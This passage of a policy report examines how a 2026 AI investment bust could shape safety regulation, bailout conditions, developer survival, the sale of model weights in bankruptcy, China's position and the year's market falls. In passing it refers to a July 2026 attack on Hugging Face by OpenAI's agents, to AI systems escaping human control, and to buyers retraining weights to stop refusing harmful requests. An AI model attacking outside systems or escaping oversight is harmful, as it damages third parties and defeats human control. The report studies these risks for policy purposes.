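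Congress may also act too slowly. Dodd-Frank took 22 months to pass. Even if a bust halved the recent pace of AI progress, time horizons would grow about eightfold in that time, from 27 hours to more than a working month.

### Accounting rules or safety rules

Existing bills and plans for an AI crash are mostly about finance and market power. In June 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). It would require a Treasury research office to collect data on how much banks, insurers and private credit funds have at stake in AI and give it to Congress, but it would not require anyone to test AI models. In Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), policy analyst Maya Jenkins praised the bill for exposing risks that private funds hide from regulators.

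Warren draws the same lesson from 2008 as Ellen does, that reformers have to prepare. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), she said most of Congress's reforms after that crash were modest because lawmakers had been unprepared. She said the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was an exception because its supporters had developed the idea before the crash. Warren proposed the bureau herself and has reason to be proud of it, but the dates support her account, since she published the idea in 2007, a year before Lehman Brothers failed.

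*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) offers one of the most detailed plans. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, wants Congress to restrict circular financing, prosecute fraud, expand unemployment insurance and ban surveillance-based advertising. He also proposes a new digital regulator and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after a 1933 law that stopped banks from combining ordinary deposits with investment banking. This would require AI models and data centers to have separate owners, because a company that owns both may build too many data centers to serve its own models.

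He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that people reacting to a crisis lack the imagination for big ideas. After 2008, much of the discussion of bolder bank reforms came about five years too late. But his plan deliberately leaves out other AI crises, such as a national security incident.

Some of his reforms could still help with safety. If Google had to sell its data centers, for example, the new owner would know how much computing power Google rented and could report very large training runs to a regulator. A new digital regulator could later take on safety tests. Accounting rules could help a little too, because a company that must disclose risks to shareholders may find it harder to hide a serious accident. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of public companies who report fraud, and Congress could extend that protection to people who report dangerous AI.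 For any of this to happen, someone would have to add safety provisions to a bill whose sponsors had other concerns.

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wrote one of the main plans for a crash. The title of his essay, *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, shows where he disagrees with people who fear catastrophe. He doubts that language models will ever automate most office work. An ally with these views might support a limit on data centers, but probably not a law meant to control superintelligence.

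### Bailouts as leverage

A company about to run out of money will accept terms it would normally fight, so a bailout could let the government impose safety rules. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and took about 61% of the company. That May, General Motors and Chrysler, which was also receiving government aid, joined other carmakers in accepting stricter national fuel-economy standards. Fuel economy was not why the two companies needed a rescue. The carmakers also wanted one national standard instead of separate state rules, as AI companies do now. A government might offer an AI developer both money and a single set of rules in return for strict safety tests.

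Safety terms could take several forms. The government could require a rescued developer to admit outside evaluators, reserve part of its compute for safety research, or get permission for very large training runs. The people writing about an AI bailout have mostly wanted other things:

- Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers rescue the industry, the public should own it.
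- Ramzanali opposes a bailout, but thinks that any company that gets one should give the public something of equal value, such as shares.
- Ramzanali also wants the government to buy data centers from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud. The Energy Department's laboratories already run data centers, and the National Science Foundation already allocates computing time to researchers.
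- Scherer opposes any bailout, with or without conditions.

In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer expects AI companies to argue that they are too important to fail and that they deserve help. He answers the first argument by saying that AI companies are unlike banks, whose customers may lose access to their money at once when the bank fails. OpenAI holds no deposits. A developer that is basically sound but short of cash can keep operating under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code while it renegotiates its debts.

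On the second, he argues that companies that borrowed too much and exaggerated what AI could do have only themselves to blame. He also thinks a bailout might fail, because chips lose value so quickly that the industry could need another bailout within a few years. Most large US airlines went bankrupt or merged in the years after the government rescued them in 2001.

Instead, Scherer would help retirees, electricity customers and people with insurance policies. He would also close the loopholes that let companies hide debt, and he would stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies cheaply after a crash.

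His reply to the comparison with banks is persuasive if only one developer fails. It is weaker if a crash also hits the banks, insurers and pension funds that lent to data centers. He also underrates how much customers now pay for AI. Bankruptcy poses another danger he doesn't discuss. A bankruptcy judge's main duty is to creditors, so a failed developer's models might go to the highest bidder rather than to whoever would guard them best.

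A government that follows Scherer's advice gives up its leverage, but that leverage is easy to overestimate. Conditions on aid bind only the companies that need it, which would probably not include Google or Microsoft. The conditions may also end when a company repays the money. In June 2009, ten large US banks got permission to repay $68 billion of bailout money, which they wanted to do partly to escape limits on pay. A government that owns shares in a developer also has a reason to want it to grow, and owning shares doesn't necessarily give the government control. The Trump administration took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and accepted no seat on the board.

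Politicians may also avoid the kind of bailout that lets them impose conditions. The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026) recalls that opponents of the 2008 bank bailout outnumbered supporters by 33 percentage points in a Pew poll. Nearly half of Americans wrongly thought the bailout had begun under Barack Obama, and Democrats in Congress who had voted for it suffered in the next election, so few politicians will want to vote openly for an AI bailout.

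The government could also help AI companies less openly. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer distinguishes overt bailouts, such as loans, from covert ones, in which the government loosens a rule or allows a merger it would normally block. Ramzanali worries about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. In Missouri, a company that invests $25 million in a data center and creates ten jobs pays no state or local sales tax. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the federal government is already bailing out the industry through subsidies, investments and help with foreign sales. Almost any subsidy to an industry could count as a bailout by that standard, but these measures would help AI companies in a bust without the single public negotiation in which a government could demand safety tests.

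### Why rules might get weaker

A government facing a recession may decide that companies need fewer rules. In April 2012, less than two years after Dodd-Frank, Obama signed a law that loosened the disclosure rules for young companies raising money. Both parties supported it as a way to create jobs. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* that the Trump administration has been loosening financial rules even during the boom. According to Vanderbilt Law School, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn spoke at the same event as Warren and called for a single federal AI rulebook that would protect people from harm and give companies the certainty they need to invest. In a slump, Congress might care more about investment than protection.

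Scherer fears a "lucky recession", in which something other than AI, such as a war or tariffs, damages the economy first. AI companies could then present themselves as innocent victims and ask for help. Fewer voters would blame the industry, so the opportunity for regulation that Ellen describes might never come.

Public anger could also produce laws that miss the most serious dangers. A ban on scraping data would do little about models that developers have already trained. Limits on surveillance at work would help employees but would not stop an AI system from attacking a computer network. Product liability is a better deterrent, but it works badly in a bust, because a company close to bankruptcy can't pay for a catastrophe and has less to lose by risking one.

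Ellen's coalition might accept some of these laws in order to pass others. Of the measures on Ellen's list, compute limits and approval before release would do the most to reduce severe risks, but the surviving companies would also have the most reason to fight them.

### A crash or an accident

The history of drug regulation suggests that a serious accident is more likely than a crash to produce a safety law. In 1933, supporters of stronger drug rules introduced a bill in Congress. The Depression had discredited business, and the same Congress passed the securities laws, but the drug bill stalled for five years. In the fall of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety. The following June, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before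 selling them.

The accident gave officials a problem that an existing proposal could address. The same thing happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating high drug prices when the public learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed a law that required proof that drugs work, but dropped his main measures on prices.

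Ellen gives four reasons not to wait for such an accident with AI. Nobody knows when it will come. An accident large enough to convince people would mean that AI was already very powerful, so the world would be harder to protect. The industry could use that power to win support for supposedly safer versions. And governments may not respond sensibly even then. Ellen points out that researchers still make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although such work may already have caused a catastrophe.

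The first two reasons are strong. The elixir's maker could recall its product, but people might not be able to recall an AI system that had escaped their control. The other two apply at least as well to a crash, because falling share prices are unlikely to make governments act sensibly if a deadly accident doesn't.

AI's record in 2026 fits the drug cases so far. Fear of a bubble led to a Senate bill about loans. The Hugging Face hack led the heads of rival AI companies to call for slower development, and the White House's accord followed. Neither produced a federal law, but the hack at least got people discussing the right subject.

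A bust could still improve the chances of a law after an accident. AI companies would have less money for lobbyists, and officials would have less AI-driven growth to protect. But the timing would matter, because if the accident happened just before the bust, Congress might become too busy with the economy to finish a safety bill.

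## Which AI developers would survive a funding squeeze, and what that would mean for safety

Whatever governments did after a bust, some AI developers would run out of money before others. The survivors would take over many of the failed companies' customers, researchers and chips, so how carefully they work would matter more than it does now. A developer's chances of surviving would depend mainly on where its money comes from.

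### Where developers get their money

Google and Meta pay for AI out of profits from advertising and, in Google's case, cloud computing. Both could save cash quickly by ordering fewer chips. Leicht doubts that a bust would hit the big developers hardest, because their success depends less than other companies' on one particular future. He also thinks many of their researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries", so fewer would leave. But a company that survives a bust could still give up on frontier models, as Meta could do while continuing to sell advertising.

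Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares to the public that June, or up to $86.25 billion if its banks used an option to sell more, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The AI business has to share that money with SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, so it would lose income if Anthropic cut back.

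Chinese developers have several kinds of backers. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from online retail and cloud computing. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder also runs DeepSeek. Zhipu (Z.ai) has received money from local governments, and it raised just over $550 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and no older business. In the table, a dash means that the AI business shares its parent's money or that there is no reliable figure. The months of funding count from the start of 2027 and come from the calculation below.

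| Developer | Main source of money | Cash | Recent result | Commitments | Months of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising and cloud profits | — | Profitable overall | — | As long as Google chooses to pay |
| Meta | Advertising profits | — | Profitable overall | — | As long as Meta chooses to pay |
| Anthropic | Customers and public shareholders | About $250 billion | $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but positive cash flow | About $895 billion | About 64 if revenue stays flat and spending doubles |
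| OpenAI | Private investors and some debt | $100–130 billion | $45 billion of cash burned in 2026 | About $750 billion by 2030 | About 23 on its own plan, 13 if revenue stays flat |
| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba | Retail and cloud profits | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund | — | — | — | — |

### OpenAI's losses and its search for money

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so its costs were $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. That loss includes shares it gave to staff. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Revenue grew faster, so the adjusted loss fell as a share of revenue from 150% to 109%.

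Estimates of OpenAI's 2025 loss vary widely by measure. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used audited documents to put it at about $38.5 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) uses a narrower measure, which matches $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue. OpenAI burned much less cash than it lost, because some costs, such as shares for staff, use no cash. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, puts its cash burn that year at $8 billion.

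A company fails when it can't pay its bills, so cash is the best guide to survival, and OpenAI's cash burn has risen sharply. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expects to burn $45 billion over the whole year, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February. 杨 attributes most of the spending to computing deals and hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. That revenue forecast looks ambitious, since OpenAI's annualized revenue has been flat since September.

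Investors have become reluctant to cover the difference. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reports that it had secured about $11 billion by early December and had given investors more time to commit. At the 2026 rate, $11 billion pays for about three months. One adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that some investors were frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances.

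Borrowing would also be expensive, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. It plans to go public in 2027, but two investors thought it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved quickly. These problems don't mean that OpenAI is about to fail, since it had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

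### Anthropic's listing and the risks in its filing

Anthropic raised about $118 billion from its November 2026 stock offering and a private share sale. overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026) puts the company's proceeds from the offering at $91.6 billion, before expenses, and adds $26 billion from the private sale of shares without ordinary voting rights. Most reports put the offering at $81 billion, which covers only the 980 million shares in the base offering at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold some of those shares, and Anthropic received nothing for them. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that its banks had used their full option to sell another 147 million shares.

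Anthropic hardly needed the money from its public offering to get through the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, out of the $141 billion it had ever raised. The offering brought the amount on hand to about $250 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that was after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because it had issued notes that convert into shares, and an accounting rule required it to report a loss when the shares became more valuable.

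Reports conflict about Anthropic's share price since the offering. The Financial Times put the company's value at $1.4 trillion at the start of December, down from $1.5 trillion at the listing, but Forlini reported that the shares were 45% above the offer price on December 4. A low price would make future share sales less attractive, but it wouldn't reduce the cash Anthropic has already raised.

The main danger to Anthropic is that its contracts bind it to suppliers more tightly than they bind customers to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Its commitments to suppliers have since reached $895 billion.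 Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts, which would make its income safer but lower.

Anthropic also had to describe its own technology as a business risk, telling investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In its amended filing of November 2, it added that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for AI dramatically speeding up progress, according to Rijo. Eight days later, it said it had reached that threshold. Extra safety rules apply above it, so Anthropic could end up paying for computing power that its own policy makes harder to use.

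### How long the cash would last

OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn in 2027, implying spending of about $145 billion. The same calculation gives spending of $80 billion for 2026. The table assumes that OpenAI starts 2027 with $100 billion, since it should burn perhaps $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and has secured $11 billion from investors. It shows how long that money would last if revenue and spending then stayed at the 2027 level and OpenAI raised no more money.

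| Spending per year | Revenue of $105 billion, as planned | Revenue of $50 billion, as now |
|---|---|---|
| $145 billion, as planned | 30 months | 13 months |
| $112.5 billion, half the planned increase | More than 13 years | 19 months |
| $80 billion, the same as in 2026 | Cash grows by $25 billion a year | 40 months |

Thirty months is too long an estimate under OpenAI's plan, because the company expects to burn more cash after 2027. In a July 2026 presentation, it projected burning $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting $85 billion for the first two years leaves about $64 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. At that rate, the $60 billion left at the end of 2027 would run out in late 2028, 23 months after the start. The 13-month estimate may be too short, since OpenAI would need less computing power if it had fewer customers than planned. Starting with $130 billion would extend that estimate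 to about 16 months.

OpenAI's fate in a bust depends heavily on whether it can get out of its computing deals. Its suppliers would have good reason to bargain. Oracle, for example, would probably rather accept a lower rent from OpenAI than look for new tenants in a glut.

Anthropic could hold out much longer. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and positive cash flow of $2.6 billion imply that it spends about $57 billion a year. If its spending doubled while its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would spend about $47 billion a year more than it earned, and $250 billion would last more than five years. If its revenue also halved, the money would last about three years. A bust could easily cause both, because many AI companies that buy from Anthropic also spend investors' money.

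### How careful the likely survivors are

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade developers' safety practices. The table lists the grades from the institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index alongside each developer's finances a year later.

| Developer | Safety grade, December 2025 | Finances, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
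| Anthropic | C+ | Strong |
| OpenAI | C+ | Weak without new investors |
| Google DeepMind | C | Very strong |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | D | Depends on SpaceX |
| Z.ai | D | Much less money than the US leaders |
| Meta | D | Very strong |
| DeepSeek | D | Unknown |
| Alibaba | D− | Profitable parent |

These grades don't rise with a developer's financial strength. Meta could fund AI through a long bust but got a D, while OpenAI, the large American developer most likely to run short, tied with Anthropic for the highest grade, a C+. A squeeze that removed OpenAI and spared Meta would leave a less careful group on average. Even a C+ is not an endorsement, because none of the eight got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might escape human control.

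The grades depend partly on what companies publish, which may not match what they do. The grades also predate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR reviews fewer companies more closely. Anthropic gave METR unusually close access in 2026 but dropped a planned check on how much compute went to safety. That figure would best show whether safety work was losing out to other projects.

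Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders who want higher profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders therefore can't simply vote to close a safety team.

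Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, which he considers good at governance but not specifically at AI safety. He also reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but although it has the best grade and plenty of cash, it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

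### Fewer rivals, and more power for each

Developers cut corners partly because they fear that a rival will get ahead, so a shakeout might make the survivors more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when speed depends more on taking risks than on skill. A smaller group would also more easily agree on limits and notice if a member broke them.

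Two companies can still race as hard as five if each thinks the winner will take everything. Competition may also intensify before it eases. Dina reports that OpenAI has already responded to its troubles with aggressive price cuts. A company near bankruptcy also has less to lose by gambling on a risky new model that might save it. The months before a developer fails could therefore be the most dangerous period.

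A shakeout would also leave decisions about advanced AI to fewer people. Founders already control Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic through shares with extra votes. The survivors depend on one another. Anthropic has committed at least $390 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX for computing power, and two of those companies build rival frontier models. If computing power became scarce again, Google could decide whether Anthropic got more of it. A small group with much better AI than anyone else might use it to gain political power, or help a government do so.

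Concentration's one advantage for safety is that inspectors can watch three companies more easily than thirty. This helps only if a government sends inspectors and the companies aren't too powerful to punish. Inspections would do nothing about models that anyone can already download.

### Products before research

A developer that needs money quickly will want to release products sooner and spend less on work that brings in no revenue. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Cuts might therefore fall on model training, because training fewer models would save far more than dismissing safety staff. It would also slow AI progress.

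Managers might not cut model development, because they need better models to keep their customers. Closing a safety team saves little money, but it removes people who might delay a release. Microsoft, for example, eliminated a responsible AI team in 2023 while investing more in OpenAI.

Customers would still pay for reliable agents, and a developer short of cash can't easily survive a lawsuit over an agent's mistake. But neither pressure gives developers much reason to do long-term safety research.

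Companies might also turn to military customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that American developers would seek defense and national security contracts because government spending is more reliable than consumer spending. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025. Defense customers might demand good security and thorough testing, but they might also want autonomous weapons, and a developer that needs the contract would find it harder to refuse to build them. Anthropic turned down some military uses of its models in 2026, when its revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

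### What would happen to a failed developer's models, chips and staff

If an AI developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want the highest price for its assets. These would include its models' weights, the files of numbers needed to run them. Whoever bought the weights could run the models without the developer's monitoring and train them further to stop refusing harmful requests. The assets would also include models the developer had judged too dangerous to release, records of its training methods, and years of users' private conversations.

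The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe in March 2025 shows how a court might handle such a sale. The company had DNA data on about 15 million people. Many states objected to a sale without customers' consent, and the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the effect on privacy. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder won the auction with a bid of $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy. The outcome was fairly reassuring, but it depended on existing privacy laws and a buyer who cared about the data. No comparable law protects the public from the sale of a dangerous AI model.

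Before a large developer went bankrupt, a richer company would probably hire its best people. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid the startup about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection continued as a smaller business. Such a deal avoids a bankruptcy auction and may move the models to a company with better security. But it can also break up a safety team, because the buyer chooses whom to hire.

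Microsoft is the most likely company to rescue OpenAI. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganization in 2025 and has rights to its technology until 2032. A sale of OpenAI's weights to a hostile foreign buyer is unlikely, since the US government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds, but that power doesn't cover a domestic buyer with a poor safety record. Theft is probably a bigger danger than a sale. Weights fit on a few hard drives, and a developer that had laid off security staff and whose remaining employees were looking for other jobs would be an easy target for spies.

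A failed company's chips would be its easiest assets to sell. Most would go to other cloud companies and developers, and cheaper chips would help universities and safety researchers as well as careless startups. Buyers wouldn't have to say how they planned to use them, unless a government had set up a register by then.

### Whether China would gain

Chatham House expects a US bust to help China in the long term. It argues that American companies that had lost their investors would raise prices and concentrate on rich customers and defense contracts. Chinese companies would then win developing countries with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. Chinese companies also have less to lose when excitement fades, because they have state as well as private funding and have promised gradual improvements rather than revolutionary ones. China could also build its AI into the networks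 and other infrastructure it sells abroad. Once a country depended on those systems, switching would be expensive, and China might be able to spy on users or shut the systems down.

One premise of this argument has held up poorly. Time horizons have grown faster since December 2025, when Chatham House described large language models as reaching a plateau, with smaller gains for higher training costs. The prediction about prices is also doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic both lowered prices in 2026 as competition increased. In a bust, idle data centers would make computing power cheaper, just as idle fiber made internet capacity cheaper after 2000. American developers might compete harder for customers in poorer countries.

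Chinese companies aren't safe from a bust either. Chinese technology shares also fell in 2026, and foreign investors who lose money on American AI often sell their Chinese holdings too. State money would limit the damage, but Chinese startups have raised relatively little. Anthropic's offering and private share sale brought in more than 200 times as much as Zhipu's Hong Kong listing.

Access to chips is the tightest constraint on Chinese AI developers. A US bust would put a glut of used Nvidia chips on the market, but American export rules would keep Chinese developers from legally buying many of them or freely renting them abroad. But approved Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Chatham House thinks Washington might tighten the controls after a bust. It doubts the controls would work well, because smugglers can get around them and they encourage China to develop its own chips.

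How close China's best models are to the American ones matters more for safety than China's share of the world's chatbot users. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a bust halves their pace for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans would make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead would be gone. If the American government then wanted its companies to spend an extra three months on safety tests, they would fall behind. In practice the lead would shrink by less, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

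## What the market falls of 2026 have shown so far

By October 2026, there had been five notable falls in AI-related shares that year. None was a bust, because the leading developers and hyperscalers could still raise money, but each is a partial test of what people expect a bust to do. One was a crash in Chinese AI shares, which matters because Chinese developers would gain most from an American bust if they avoided one of their own.

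| Fall | Size | Reported causes | Recovery by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, February 23 | S&P 500 down 1% in a day, some software shares down more than 9% | Fear that AI would replace office workers and software companies, and new tariffs | Shares were rising again within two days |
| South Korea, June 19 to July 30 | Main index down 40% | Doubts about AI spending, Chinese competition, borrowed money | More than a third by October 2, all of it lost again since |
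| China, July to late October | STAR 50 index down 40% | Very high prices, doubts about demand, trade restrictions | None by October 27 |
| United States, October 6 to November 20 | S&P 500 down just over 10% | Doubts about returns, debt, interest rates, politics, trouble at Nvidia | Half at most |
| United States, December 4 | S&P 500 down 1.5%, Nvidia down 8% | OpenAI's flat revenue and a Senate hearing about Nvidia | Too early to tell |

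### The Citrini report

On Sunday, February 22, a small investment research firm called Citrini Research published a 7,000-word story set in June 2028. Its premise, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is that optimists are right about AI and "that's actually bearish", meaning bad for share prices. In the story, AI agents take over so much office work that US unemployment reaches 10.2%. People who have lost well-paid jobs spend less and stop paying their mortgages, and the S&P 500 falls 38%.

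The next day, IBM's shares fell 13%, and shares in the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%, according to *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026). The story was not the only cause, since President Trump had just raised tariffs and investors had for weeks been selling shares in companies that AI might replace. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had already dropped 1.6% on February 12, more than it did after Citrini's story. The software company AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value that day, even though its profits beat analysts' expectations.

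Economists and investors soon attacked the story. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities accused Citrini of ignoring basic economics. Citrini had called the story "a scenario, not a prediction". Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* recounts that Alap Shah, the story's co-author, confirmed that his hedge fund had bet against companies it expected AI to disrupt. He therefore stood to gain if readers believed the story.

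Investors sold these shares because they feared AI would work too well, which is the opposite of what most people mean by a bursting bubble. A fall like this takes little money away from AI developers and may even bring them more. Later that week, the payments company Block said it would cut 40% of its staff, which its chief executive credited to AI, and its shares rose 25%.

### South Korea and China

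South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make the memory chips that AI data centers need. It reached a record on June 19 and then fell for six weeks. On July 28 it dropped 10.84%, its largest one-day fall on record. The next day it fell as low as about 44% below its peak and closed 39.7% below it, based on the figures in *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (Lee, 2026). SK hynix lost 9.61% that day even though it had just announced record profits.

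Investors feared that spending on AI data centers would slow and that the Chinese chipmaker CXMT would take customers from the Korean companies. These fears can't explain why Korean shares fell so much further than American ones. The S&P 500 had risen slightly the night before the July 29 fall. In *South Korea's stock market crash*, Basu (2026) blames the market's dependence on a few companies and the many investors who had bought shares with borrowed money. When prices fell, lenders demanded repayment and those investors had to sell.

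Leveraged funds added to the selling. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return of SK hynix's shares. With $100 million from investors, it holds a $200 million position. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $20 million, which leaves $80 million of investors' money and a $180 million position. The position must be twice the investors' money, or $160 million, so the fund has to sell $20 million of shares that are already falling.

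The KOSPI rose a record 17.91% on July 31 and passed 7,000 again by early October, but then fell back. *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026) reported a close of 5,518 on December 3, about 41% below the June peak and lower than any close in July. Korean shares have therefore had the large and lasting fall that is half of the definition of a bust.

China's STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen 40% in less than four months by October 27, losing about $480 billion in market value. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) found no single trigger. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers.

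High prices are probably the best explanation. At its most expensive, the STAR 50 cost nearly 250 times its companies' yearly earnings, and after the fall it still cost about 100 times. With unchanged earnings, a 40% fall in price would have brought it down only to about 150 times, so earnings must have risen by roughly half while the shares were falling. Investors were paying less for growing profits, as Cisco's shareholders did after 2000.

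### The American correction and December 4

American stocks began to fall after reaching a record high on October 6. The Nasdaq was in a correction by November 5, two days after the midterm elections. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) attributes that day's selling to fear that Democratic gains would slow data center construction. On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Estrada's article on Nvidia's accounts later described Huang as back in the job. On November 20, the S&P 500 dropped 3.59%, its seventh straight daily loss, and also entered a correction. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the memory chipmaker Micron each lost roughly 12–14%, according to *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

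ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) lists other worries, including whether AI would earn enough, how much companies were borrowing and whether interest rates would rise. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of the fall came from doubts about AI's usefulness. Of the 14 earlier falls since 1983 in which the S&P 500 closed at least 10% below a record, five became bear markets.

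The drop on December 4 had a clearer cause, the report that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months. Nvidia also had a second problem, though, because senators had publicly questioned Huang the day before. Forlini reported that Anthropic's shares were roughly flat on December 4. This suggests that investors were more worried about OpenAI and its suppliers than about demand for AI in general.

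### Why these are weak tests

The deep falls were in Asia, where few of the leading AI developers' investors are based. The American falls were short. Chipmakers lost much more of their value than companies that train frontier models. A fall in Samsung's shares, for example, doesn't directly reduce what OpenAI can spend on training.

The effects would also take time to appear. The data centers that opened in late 2026 reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025. The hyperscalers announced their latest spending plans in October, before the S&P 500 entered its correction, and will not report again until early 2027. The Korean crash could have affected spending by now, but the November correction is too recent.

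### Spending, chip orders and new models

The four largest hyperscalers kept raising their spending after July despite falling share prices, and in October all four still expected to spend more in 2027. Microsoft made a small cut that month, but blamed it on late suppliers. This suggests that falling share prices do not quickly slow AI development.

Chip orders also held up. South Korea's exports reached a record of more than $121.6 billion in November, about double the total a year earlier, mainly because of chips (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). Memory prices had also risen, so the number of chips exported grew less than their value. Customers may also have ordered those chips months earlier. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are a better guide to the future, and they grew by 40% between July and October, after the Korean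 crash.

AI companies kept releasing new models during the November correction. OpenAI and Google released models that month, and Amazon released one on December 1. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, counted four Google models in seven weeks. Developers had trained these models before the correction, so the releases show only that a fall in share prices doesn't interrupt work that is nearly finished. METR reported its fastest growth in time horizons on the same day the S&P 500 entered its correction.

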